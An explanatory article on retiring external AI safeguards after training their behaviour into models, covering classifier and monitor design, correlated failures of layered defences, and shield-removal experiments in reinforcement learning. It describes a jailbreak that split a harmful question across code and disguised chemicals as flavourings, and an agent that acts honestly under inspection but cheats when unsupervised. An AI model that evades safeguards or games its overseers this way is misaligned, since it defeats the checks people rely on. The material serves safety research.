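# When an external AI safeguard can be retired after its behavior is trained into the model

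## External safeguards and what it means to train them into a model

An external safeguard is a check on an AI model that runs outside the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The check can block, alter, reroute or flag the model's inputs or outputs. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually combine such checks with safety training, which changes the weights so that the model declines a dangerous request or answers it harmlessly. OpenAI uses both and calls the combination "defense in depth" in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

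Since external safeguards and training aim at the same conduct, a developer can shift work from one to the other. If training teaches the model to do what a safeguard used to enforce, the safeguard may seem unnecessary. Retiring a safeguard means removing it from deployment, or taking away its power to block, because the developer thinks the model no longer needs it.

### The main kinds of safeguard

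The most familiar kind of external safeguard is a classifier on inputs and outputs, and Meta's Llama Guard is a typical example. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes Llama Guard as a language model that takes a prompt, optionally a response, and a list of hazard categories, and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories violated. A runtime filter is a classifier that can stop an input, an output or an action while the system is in use.

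Classifiers that check the prompt and the answer separately can miss an attack that is only apparent when the two are read together. The AI company Anthropic first guarded its Claude models with one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past both. They scattered fragments of a harmful question through a computer program, so that the prompt looked harmless, and told the model to refer to chemicals as food flavorings, so that the answer did too. Anthropic then used a single classifier that evaluates each part of the answer together with the prompt. Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, though it is based on very few events.

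Action filters do the same job for systems that act, such as a language model agent that writes to databases or calls other software. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, researchers call such a filter a shield. It blocks actions that are unsafe according to a model of the environment, even if the learned program would choose them. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, give the example of a robot with a rule against touching the stove. They add that roboticists rarely treat safety as something a machine learns once and then keeps.

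A monitor watches and reports, and it may also block. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal checking model, Safety Reasoner, without making the user wait for its verdict, and the company can still step in if the verdict is bad. Anthropic's defenses for its model Claude Fable 5, listed in *Redeploying Fable 5*, include analyzing patterns of misuse after the fact. Some monitors work on the model's internal activations instead of its text, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations.

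A router sends some requests to a different model. When a classifier flags a message to Fable 5, the conversation can pass to a less capable Claude model. According to Anthropic's help pages, users can switch this off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's original plan for requests about building frontier language models, which was to limit the model's effectiveness without notifying the user, by modifying prompts, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal activations) or applying light fine-tuning. After an outcry, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback to its model Opus 4.8, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded. The abandoned plan shows that safeguards can't always be clearly classed as outside or inside the model's weights.

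Corrective instructions go into the system prompt, the text an operator places ahead of the user's message. Some are permanent, and others are added only when a check calls for them, as in *Safety Context Injection* (2026), where a small guard model assesses each request before the protected model receives it. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, compress the instruction to a random eight-character string. The model has learned to associate this string with refusing, so a moderation filter can make it refuse a flagged request by inserting the string.

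### Training the behavior into the weights

Distillation is training a model to reproduce the decisions of another system, here a safeguard. If it works, the model has trained-in behavior, meaning it acts safely with no external safeguard running. Developers have three main ways to produce this behavior.

The simplest method is to rewrite the training targets. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from pairs of an input and a desired answer. The developer runs the safeguard over the answers and replaces any it rejects with a refusal or an action it allows. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a related method in which the model criticizes its own drafts against written principles, revises them, and is then trained on the revisions. Si and colleagues also worked from written policies. They had the model Qwen3-8B produce a lawful answer, an unfiltered one and a refusal for each of about 11,000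 English prompts, then trained it on all three, each paired with its own string. With rewritten targets, the model learns only from the approved answer, so the data doesn't show how close the rejected one came to being acceptable.

A developer can instead use the safeguard's verdict as a reward or penalty in reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen Team did this in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), giving the small model Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 when the guard judged its output safe and 0 otherwise. On a test of mostly harmful requests, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, the model's share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, as graded by a different model. The reward did not account for helpfulness, and the model reached this score by refusing nearly every request. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

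The team then tried a reward based on a helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. Refusals dropped to 5.3%, and safe answers dropped to 86.5%. A second grader, WildGuard, rated 98.1% of the same model's answers safe. The choice of grader therefore considerably affects how much of the guard's standard the model appears to have absorbed.

Context distillation is the method for retiring an instruction: it trains the model to act without the instruction as it did with it. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had a prompt of 4,600 words, made of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, which took up room in the model's limited context window and cost computation on every use. Simply fine-tuning on the prompt's text would not have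 done the same job. A model that has the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will expect 64 next; a model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, and does not expect 64 straight away. So they minimized

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0(X \mid C)$ is the original model's probability for a text $X$ when it follows the prompt $C$, $p_\theta(X)$ is the trained model's probability for the same text without the prompt, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. When $D_{KL}$ is zero, the trained model without the prompt behaves exactly like the original model with it. Distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did, though human testers noticed a small loss of quality. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step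 reasoning.

That early version trains on a fixed body of text, so the student model gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, changed this. The student writes an answer without the prompt; a frozen teacher that has the prompt assigns its own probability to each successive word fragment; training pulls the student toward the teacher along the path the student actually took. One of their tests used a safety prompt for recognizing hateful or harmful posts. The accuracies, in percent, were:

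| Model | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Earlier distillation, no prompt | On-policy distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The prompt looks redundant on these figures. But the trained models beat the prompted originals, so they learned something beyond the prompt, probably from the extra training examples. The task is also narrow, and sorting posts is very different from resisting a user who is trying to extract something dangerous.

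Developers also can't assume that restoring a retired prompt will simply undo its removal. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) restored the same kind of safety prompt to four models after on-policy distillation. Between 4.8% and 7.5% of the answers the models had got right without the prompt became wrong, although one model's overall accuracy still rose because the prompt corrected more answers than it spoiled. They suggest that ordinary distillation constrains only the model's behavior without the prompt, so its behavior with the prompt can drift. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the model's behavior with and without the prompt reduced the range to 2.0–4.2%. Their main results don't include a matching rate for the models before distillation, so some of these errors might follow any change of prompt. Even so, a developer who plans to restore the old prompt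 if something goes wrong should first test the distilled model with it.

### Degrees of retirement

Once a developer removes a safeguard completely, they can no longer count what it would have caught. They can instead use shadow running, which keeps the safeguard running but unable to block, so that it only logs what it would have stopped. Cunningham and colleagues used this method on a new safeguard rather than one being retired, to measure how often a classifier system would flag real traffic. Shadow running ends the safeguard's false refusals, but it saves no computation and lets the harmful output it detects go through.

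Checking one conversation in a hundred costs about a hundredth as much as checking all of them, but a failure that happens fifty times a week will appear in the sample about once every two weeks.

A safeguard can also be replaced by a check that uses less computation, which can be an improvement. Anthropic's newer system screens every exchange with a light first stage and sends only what that stage flags to a more computationally demanding classifier. An early version sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier and cut computation by a factor of 5.4, of which a factor of 3 came from updating that classifier. With a probe as the first stage, the system used less than a fortieth of the original computation. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of attacks nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in the detail an unguarded model would give.

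Researchers also distill guards into smaller guards. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trains probes to reproduce Llama Guard's labels and tests whether the probes transfer from one model family to another. Transfer needs testing because a probe depends on the activations of the model it guards. This also makes the probe a less independent check on that model than a guard that uses only the text, though it is still separate from the model.

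### The case for retiring a check and the case for keeping it

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic trade-off between separate guards and safety training. A separate guard uses computation on every request, but its developers can update it without changing the main model. Safety training adds no computation per request, but it entangles safe behavior with everything else the model does. As a result, developers must retrain and redeploy the whole model to make a correction, and the training can lower performance on unrelated tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax.

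Their proposed compromise is a small add-on network that reuses the main model's internal computations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a separate guard of the same size doubled the computation, while the best add-on needed less than 1% extra and did about as well or better on four tests of harmful or false content. The add-on eases the conflict between saving computation and keeping the safeguard easy to update, but it does little to make the safeguard independent of the model, because it works from the same internal representations as the model it checks.

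Cost is the most obvious reason to retire a check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and OpenAI has spent as much as 16% of total computation on safety reasoning in some launches. Checks also add delay, because each input or output filter needs its own pass through a guard model (*Safety Beyond the Interface*, 2026). Filters also refuse some harmless requests. Anthropic's first system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. When a company publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them can leave the filter out, so trained-in behavior may be the only protection that remains. OpenAI tells developers that they decide "how, if at all" to use the conclusions of its open guard model.

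However, an input that defeats the model's training may not defeat a separately built check. A separate check can also keep its own record of what it stopped and when, and it is quick to change. For example, OpenAI can revise the written policy that Safety Reasoner applies faster than it could retrain a classifier. By contrast, *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that safety training takes substantial resources to update once a model is in use.

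How much these considerations matter in a given system depends largely on the safeguard's unique catches, meaning the harmful outputs it stops that the model alone would have let through. A low number does not by itself show that the model is safe, because the safeguard may be weak where the model is weak. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), an unmodified Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of 105 harmful requests that a model had answered.

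## What probability theory says a second layer is worth

The cost of removing a filter is the loss of its unique catches, and three quantities determine how many of those there are. Let $N$ be the number of harmful requests in some period, $m$ the share of them on which the model itself fails, and $c$ the conditional catch rate, meaning the share of the model's own failures that the filter stops. The model fails $N \times m$ times and the filter stops a share $c$ of those failures, so removing it adds

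$$N \times m \times c \ \text{ harmful outputs.}$$

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the same expression for a single request: the first layer's failure rate times the probability that the second layer blocks what the first let through. Llama Guard 3's 5% catch rate on requests a model had already answered is a measured value of $c$.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three quantities interact:

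| Situation | $N$ | $m$ | $c$ | Model's failures | Added by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 10,000 | 2% | 95% | 200 | 190 |
| Weaker filter | 10,000 | 2% | 40% | 200 | 80 |
| Weaker filter, after distillation | 10,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Weaker filter, after distillation, new kind of request | 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 100 | 60 |

Distillation lowers both $m$ and $c$ here. If it creates no new failures, it has removed 70 of the 80 that the weaker filter used to catch and 80 of the 120 that the filter used to miss. That is roughly what one would expect, since the model learned from the filter's verdicts. On a new kind of request the training helps much less, while the filter still catches 60 failures in 100. A tenth as many requests therefore cost six times as many harmful outputs. Distillation can use up a filter's value on familiar inputs and leave it intact on new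 ones, and a developer who tests only on familiar inputs won't see the difference. (The filter might equally be useless on the new requests, in which case removing it would cost nothing there.)

A developer might instead ask whether the distilled model alone is as safe as the old model was with its filter. The old model and filter together let through $N \times m \times (1-c)$ harmful outputs, which is 120 with the weaker filter and 10 with the strong one. The distilled model alone lets through 50, which is fewer than the old model with the weaker filter but five times as many as with the strong one. To match the latter, it would need a failure rate of 0.1%.

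Developers rarely know $c$. They usually know the filter's catch rate on harmful requests in general, and the two are equal only if the filter's failures are independent of the model's. For two layers that see the same input and fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures and $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of layer $i$'s result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Take a model that fails on 2% of harmful requests and a filter that misses 5% of them. If $\rho$ is zero, the filter catches 95% of the model's failures. If $\rho$ is 0.3, it catches only 49%, although its score on a standard test would be the same.

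### Why layers fail on the same inputs

Common-cause failure means several layers fail together because they share a weakness, such as a power supply or a mistaken specification. Chemical engineers have formal rules for which layers count as independent. But layers that share no parts can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs. At the time, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote, a method called N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee defined the difficulty $\theta(x)$ of an input $x$ as the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on it. Two separately written programs both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging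 over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The squared mean is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when every input is equally difficult.

In their illustration, two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent. This is because one coin landing tails is evidence that the condition favors tails. Likewise, a model's failure on a request is evidence that the request is hard, and so that the filter may fail on it too.

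The effect is small for the coins but can be enormous where failures are rare and concentrated in a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty, so they assumed a distribution they found plausible, in which about 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Under that assumption, a majority vote of five programs would fail about a hundred times less often than one program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

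The theorem is about averages over many possible pairs of programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, so a developer with one model and one filter has to measure how often those two fail on the same inputs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalized the result to programs that come from different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

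$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If one coin has a 40% chance of tails whenever the other has a 60% chance, and vice versa, both land tails only 24% of the time. So two layers can do better than independent layers would if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. For a filter, this would mean catching a larger share of the model's failures than of harmful requests in general. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think the covariance is probably not negative in practice, at least usually.

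The best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's (1986) *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests on them. Individually the versions were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Their result shows that multiplying failure rates overstates what redundancy achieves, not that redundancy is useless.

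### Shared failures among AI safeguards

AI developers' appeals to "defense in depth" also depend on whether the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in one case in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail in one case in ten, and the last nine add nothing.

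Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability or a model that pretends to be aligned. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision shared almost all of their failure modes. All but one of the seven were vulnerable to a model drawing the wrong general lesson from its safety training. These are reasoned judgments, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and they did not assess monitoring. Still, if they are right, distilling a filter into the model means relying on techniques that already share many weaknesses to do the filter's job.

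Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap directly, using 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard ought to block. One layer consisted of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions. Independence predicts that they would miss about 6 together, but they missed 29, so one judge caught only about half of what the other let through. The rules missed more than either judge on their own. Yet they caught 52 of the 59 actions that one of these judges missed, or 88%. (These counts treat a referral to a human as a catch.)

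Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all fail})}{\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Two layers with independent failures give $n = 2$. With referrals counted as misses, every pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge between 1.9 and 2.1. Buying judges from different companies hardly helped: a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek came to 1.26.

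The rules could not safely replace a judge, though. They missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a field they were not written for, mainly cloud and software infrastructure. Yang found no clear correlation between the rules and judges in the data, but did not establish that they were independent. On examples from another research team, the pairs of rules and judge fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody in the study tried to get past both layers, as a real attacker would.

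Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the larger rule set caught nothing new that any group of three judges had missed. Developers therefore can't tell from a filter's own miss rate alone whether it catches more of what the other layers miss.

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied attackers who adapt to each defense. They tested seven safeguards around two open models and recorded which harmful requests an attacker could get past each one. No pair of safeguards differed measurably more in which requests got through than two separate attacks on a model with no safeguard. Much of the overlap arose because harmful answers were easier to elicit for some requests than for others, the kind of variation Eckhardt and Lee's theorem describes. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on how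 Yang measured it, so it's unclear how much of the problem a better choice of layers could fix.

Guards that are language models may also become less independent as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are after correcting for agreement expected by chance. By chance alone, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. After this correction, more capable models still made more similar mistakes. Models also graded similar models more generously. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, though the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The study used exam questions rather than harmful requests, so the size of the effect may not carry over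 to safety filters. As of November 2026, *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the protections around AI agents fail independently enough for layering to give real assurance.

### Training one layer on the other's verdicts

Distillation further connects the layers, since the model learns from the filter. Some of the resulting drop in $c$ is harmless, because the filter catches less when the model stops making mistakes that the filter used to catch.

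The filter's mistakes are a bigger concern. When the filter passes a harmful answer, that answer stays in the training data as an approved one. A model that would have refused the request may learn to answer it, and the filter will miss this failure because its own error caused it. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, distillation can raise the covariance on the inputs it covers, though the two layers may stay as different as before on other inputs.

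Distillation closely resembles back-to-back software testing, in which programmers run two versions of a program on the same inputs and investigate wherever the outputs disagree. This testing misses any fault that produces the same wrong output in both versions. Popov and Littlewood consider it intuitively obvious that such testing makes each version more reliable but the pair less diverse. Distillation also removes disagreements, but always by changing the model to match the filter.

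Training the filter's behavior into the model can make the two together less safe than before, but only if it adds new failures. Suppose training cuts the model's own failures from 200 to 100, but 50 of the 100 are new ones that the strong filter can't detect. The model alone is safer, yet the pair now lets through at least 50 harmful outputs instead of 10. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli found in simulated driving that improving a car's controller could make its safety monitor less effective. They report that a round of training can even make the controller's own behavior safer and the vehicle less safe. The controller had not been trained on the monitor's behavior, so the effect can occur without distillation.

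### Pairing a complex layer with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analyzed it so thoroughly, that it is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail at all. For B the assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect, instead of a failure rate. Then

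$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B is imperfect})$$

The system can't fail if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. Even then, the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on how hard the current input is, so A's failure on that input doesn't make a fault in B any more likely. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

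For example, if A fails once in 1,000 dangerous situations and there is a 1% chance that B has any fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 such situations. The bound requires B to cover the same danger as A, and there must be real grounds for believing that B may be perfect, such as a proof or an exhaustive analysis. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) specify that the bound is the product of the true probabilities. An assessor has only estimates of both, and the same misunderstanding of the task could make both estimates too optimistic. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

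A learned classifier is a poor candidate for channel B. Once it has missed a single harmful request it was meant to stop, the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound reduces to A's failure rate. Hired attackers found two serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's improved classifier system, so it is imperfect, though still a good filter. A classifier might qualify if it had few enough possible inputs to test every one, but that is impossible with open-ended text.

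Simple code isn't sufficient either. Yang's rules are simple and predictable, but they missed half of the harmful actions in an unfamiliar field because "harmful" is hard to express as a list of text patterns. The argument suits dangers that engineers can define exactly, such as an agent writing to a database. A permission check can prevent this if the agent has no other route to the database. Training the agent to leave the database alone doesn't replace the check, because with the numbers above, the agent alone would have to become a hundred times more reliable to keep the same bound.

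### The case against extra layers

The formula $N \times m \times c$ assumes that the model would fail equally often with or without the filter. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives a reason to doubt this. After the September 11 attacks, the United States rushed more security forces to its nuclear facilities, and the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could reduce security. Each new guard might be working for the enemy, and extra parts make a system more complex and create new ways for all of it to fail. Guards may also slacken because they count on one another, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

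All of this could happen around an AI model. A team that relies on a filter may put less work into the model's own training, which raises $m$, or release the model for riskier uses, which raises $N$. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated adding guards to a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments offer some support for the point about complexity. Their stack let through more attacks than the layers' separate results implied, in every comparison precise enough to tell. It also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, against a predicted 60%.

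But shared failures alone can't make an additional filter harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but doesn't eliminate it, as long as the second layer blocks something the first lets through. Removing the filter would reduce harm only if its presence had made the model or its use considerably worse.

With the filter, $N \times m \times (1-c)$ harmful outputs get through. If $N$ stays the same, removing the filter breaks even only if the model's failure rate $m$ then falls by the share $c$ that the filter caught. If the filter catches 95% of the model's failures, better work on the model would have to eliminate 95% of them, which is hard to believe. If it catches only 20%, eliminating 20% would be enough. Sagan's argument is therefore strongest against filters that add little because distillation has already trained most of their behavior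 into the model. Even then, removing the filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the failures it would have caught get through immediately, while any gain from more careful training has to wait for the next version of the model.

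## Experiments that switch off a safety filter after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the easiest setting in which to measure what share of a model's failures a filter catches. A researcher can train an agent in a simulated world, run it with and without the filter, and count the crashes each time. The filter can also be exact, because the researcher wrote the world's rules and can work out which actions are unsafe.

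When researchers removed the safety filter used in training, some policies (the rules by which agents choose their actions) stayed fairly safe, while others did worse than policies trained without a filter. The outcome depends largely on what the agent learned in training about the actions the filter blocked.

### What an agent learns about blocked actions

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two kinds of shield. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, which can bias what the agent learns.

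For an invented example, suppose a robot stands at the top of a staircase. Turning left makes it fall, which costs 100 points, and turning right earns 10. A post-shield changes every left turn into a right turn. What the robot learns depends on how the training program records the swap:

| Training | Learned value of left | Learned value of right |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | −100 | 10 |
| Filter, program records the proposed action | 10 | 10 |
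| Filter, program records the action taken | none | 10 |
| Filter, program records the proposed action and deducts 30 per correction | −20 | 10 |

If the program records the proposed action, left and right look equally good. If it records the action taken, the robot gets no information about left, and a neural network will guess from similar situations. A pre-shield has the same effect. Only the penalty gives the robot a reason to avoid left without falling first. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that algorithms that learn only from their current policy's choices must record the proposed action, while other algorithms can record either.

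*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a general account of the problem. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent always takes the action its policy selects. The paper's modified-action version adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Because this function can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in another situation before letting it act.

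Langlois and Everitt tested such a supervisor on an agent that chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. The reward has a flaw, so cheating pays better than honest work: 1 point against 0 in simulation, and 3 against 2 in reality. If the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor first checks what its policy does in simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3 points. The researchers trained four algorithms 100 times each, and every run of an algorithm ended in the same policy. (The rewards below ignore a 10% chance that the environment reverses the agent's choice of task.)

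| Algorithm | Task chosen | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Cheat | Cheat | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheat | Cheat | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheat | Cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Cheat | 3 |

Q-learning values each action as if the agent will be free to take the best action next, so its estimates don't account for the supervisor's interventions. Virtual Sarsa similarly assumes that the agent's next action will be the one its policy selects. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so it learns that the real task ends badly and avoids it. Evolution strategies test whole policies and keep those with the highest reward, which leads them to a policy that behaves well under inspection and cheats afterward.

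The supervisor affected which task the four agents chose and how they behaved under inspection, but all four still cheated in the real task when nobody intervened.

The flawed reward is partly to blame. If the reward had punished the harmful action properly, an algorithm that ignores the filter would be ideal for a developer who plans to remove it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that is best without the filter. But the proof requires the agent to take every action in every situation infinitely often, which is impossible if the filter always blocks harmful actions. The agent must either cause some harm in training or learn about blocked actions in another way, such as through a penalty.

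### CBF-RL: a filter and a penalty together

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies with both a filter and a penalty, then removed the filter. The Caltech team works on humanoid robots, which have little computing power to spare for a filter that must solve an optimization problem at every step.

Their filter uses a control barrier function $h(q)$, a number that is positive when the robot's position $q$ is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. In their navigation test, $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The robot's velocity $v$ must satisfy

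$$\nabla h(q)^\top v \ge -\alpha\, h(q)$$

The left side is the rate at which the robot gains distance from the obstacle, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may approach an obstacle, but only at a speed proportional to the distance that remains. If the policy proposes a velocity that breaks this condition, the filter makes the smallest change that restores it:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v_{\text{policy}} + \frac{b - a^\top v_{\text{policy}}}{\|a\|^2}\,a, \qquad a = \nabla h(q),\quad b = -\alpha\, h(q)$$

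For example, with $\alpha = 2$ and a wall half a meter away, the robot may approach the wall at up to 1 meter per second. If the policy outputs 1.5, the filter reduces it to 1 and leaves any motion parallel to the wall unchanged. The formula gives the corrected velocity directly, so the filter doesn't have to solve an optimization problem during training. The condition is derived for continuous motion, but Yang and colleagues prove that it carries over to a step-by-step simulation with an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter.

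The policy's reward includes an extra term:

$$r = \max(a^\top v_{\text{policy}} - b,\ 0) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v_{\text{policy}} - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

The exponential and the −1 together form the penalty. Their sum is zero when the filter changes nothing and falls toward −1 as the correction grows. The part with the maximum, as printed, is a bonus for meeting the condition by a margin. In the navigation task, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the team multiplied the whole term by 100, so the correction in the example would reduce the reward by about 63 points. Progress toward the goal adds at most 20 points per step, and hitting an obstacle subtracts 1.

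The team trained four policies, with the filter, the extra reward term, both or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. The success rates were:

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A developer could not have told the two filter-trained policies apart while the filter was on, but their success rates differed by 54 percentage points once it was off. The policy trained with only the filter did even worse than the one trained with neither, presumably because it had come to depend on the filter's corrections.

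The policy trained with both did much better, but its failures still rose from 10 to 73 in 1,000 layouts when the filter was off. If the filter caused no failures of its own, its conditional catch rate was about 86%, even though training had already taught the policy most of the filter's behavior.

The penalty seems to account for nearly all the improvement in unfiltered success. Adding the filter to the penalty raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, though the filter did speed up learning and prevent crashes during training. The 51.4% baseline was also probably easy to beat, since that policy lost only one point for a collision, plus whatever it could have earned afterward.

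The filter's contribution was clearer when the researchers added random noise to the robot's velocity, scaled to 20% of its maximum speed. Without the filter running, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty then succeeded 91.7% of the time, while the penalty-only policy's success rate fell to 87.6%. With the filter on, the policy trained with both stayed at 99.0%. Yang and colleagues describe the noise as part of training, so these figures probably don't show how the policies would handle a disturbance absent from training.

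The team then trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot with no filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without seeing them, sensing only its own joints and motion. On 30-centimeter steps, the robot caught its foot and stumbled under a policy trained without the filter and penalty, but it climbed up and down under the new policy. These trials show that the method can work outside simulation. But they compared the new policy with an ordinary one rather than with the same policy behind a filter, so they don't show how removing the filter affected the robot's behavior.

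### Removing a shield suddenly or gradually

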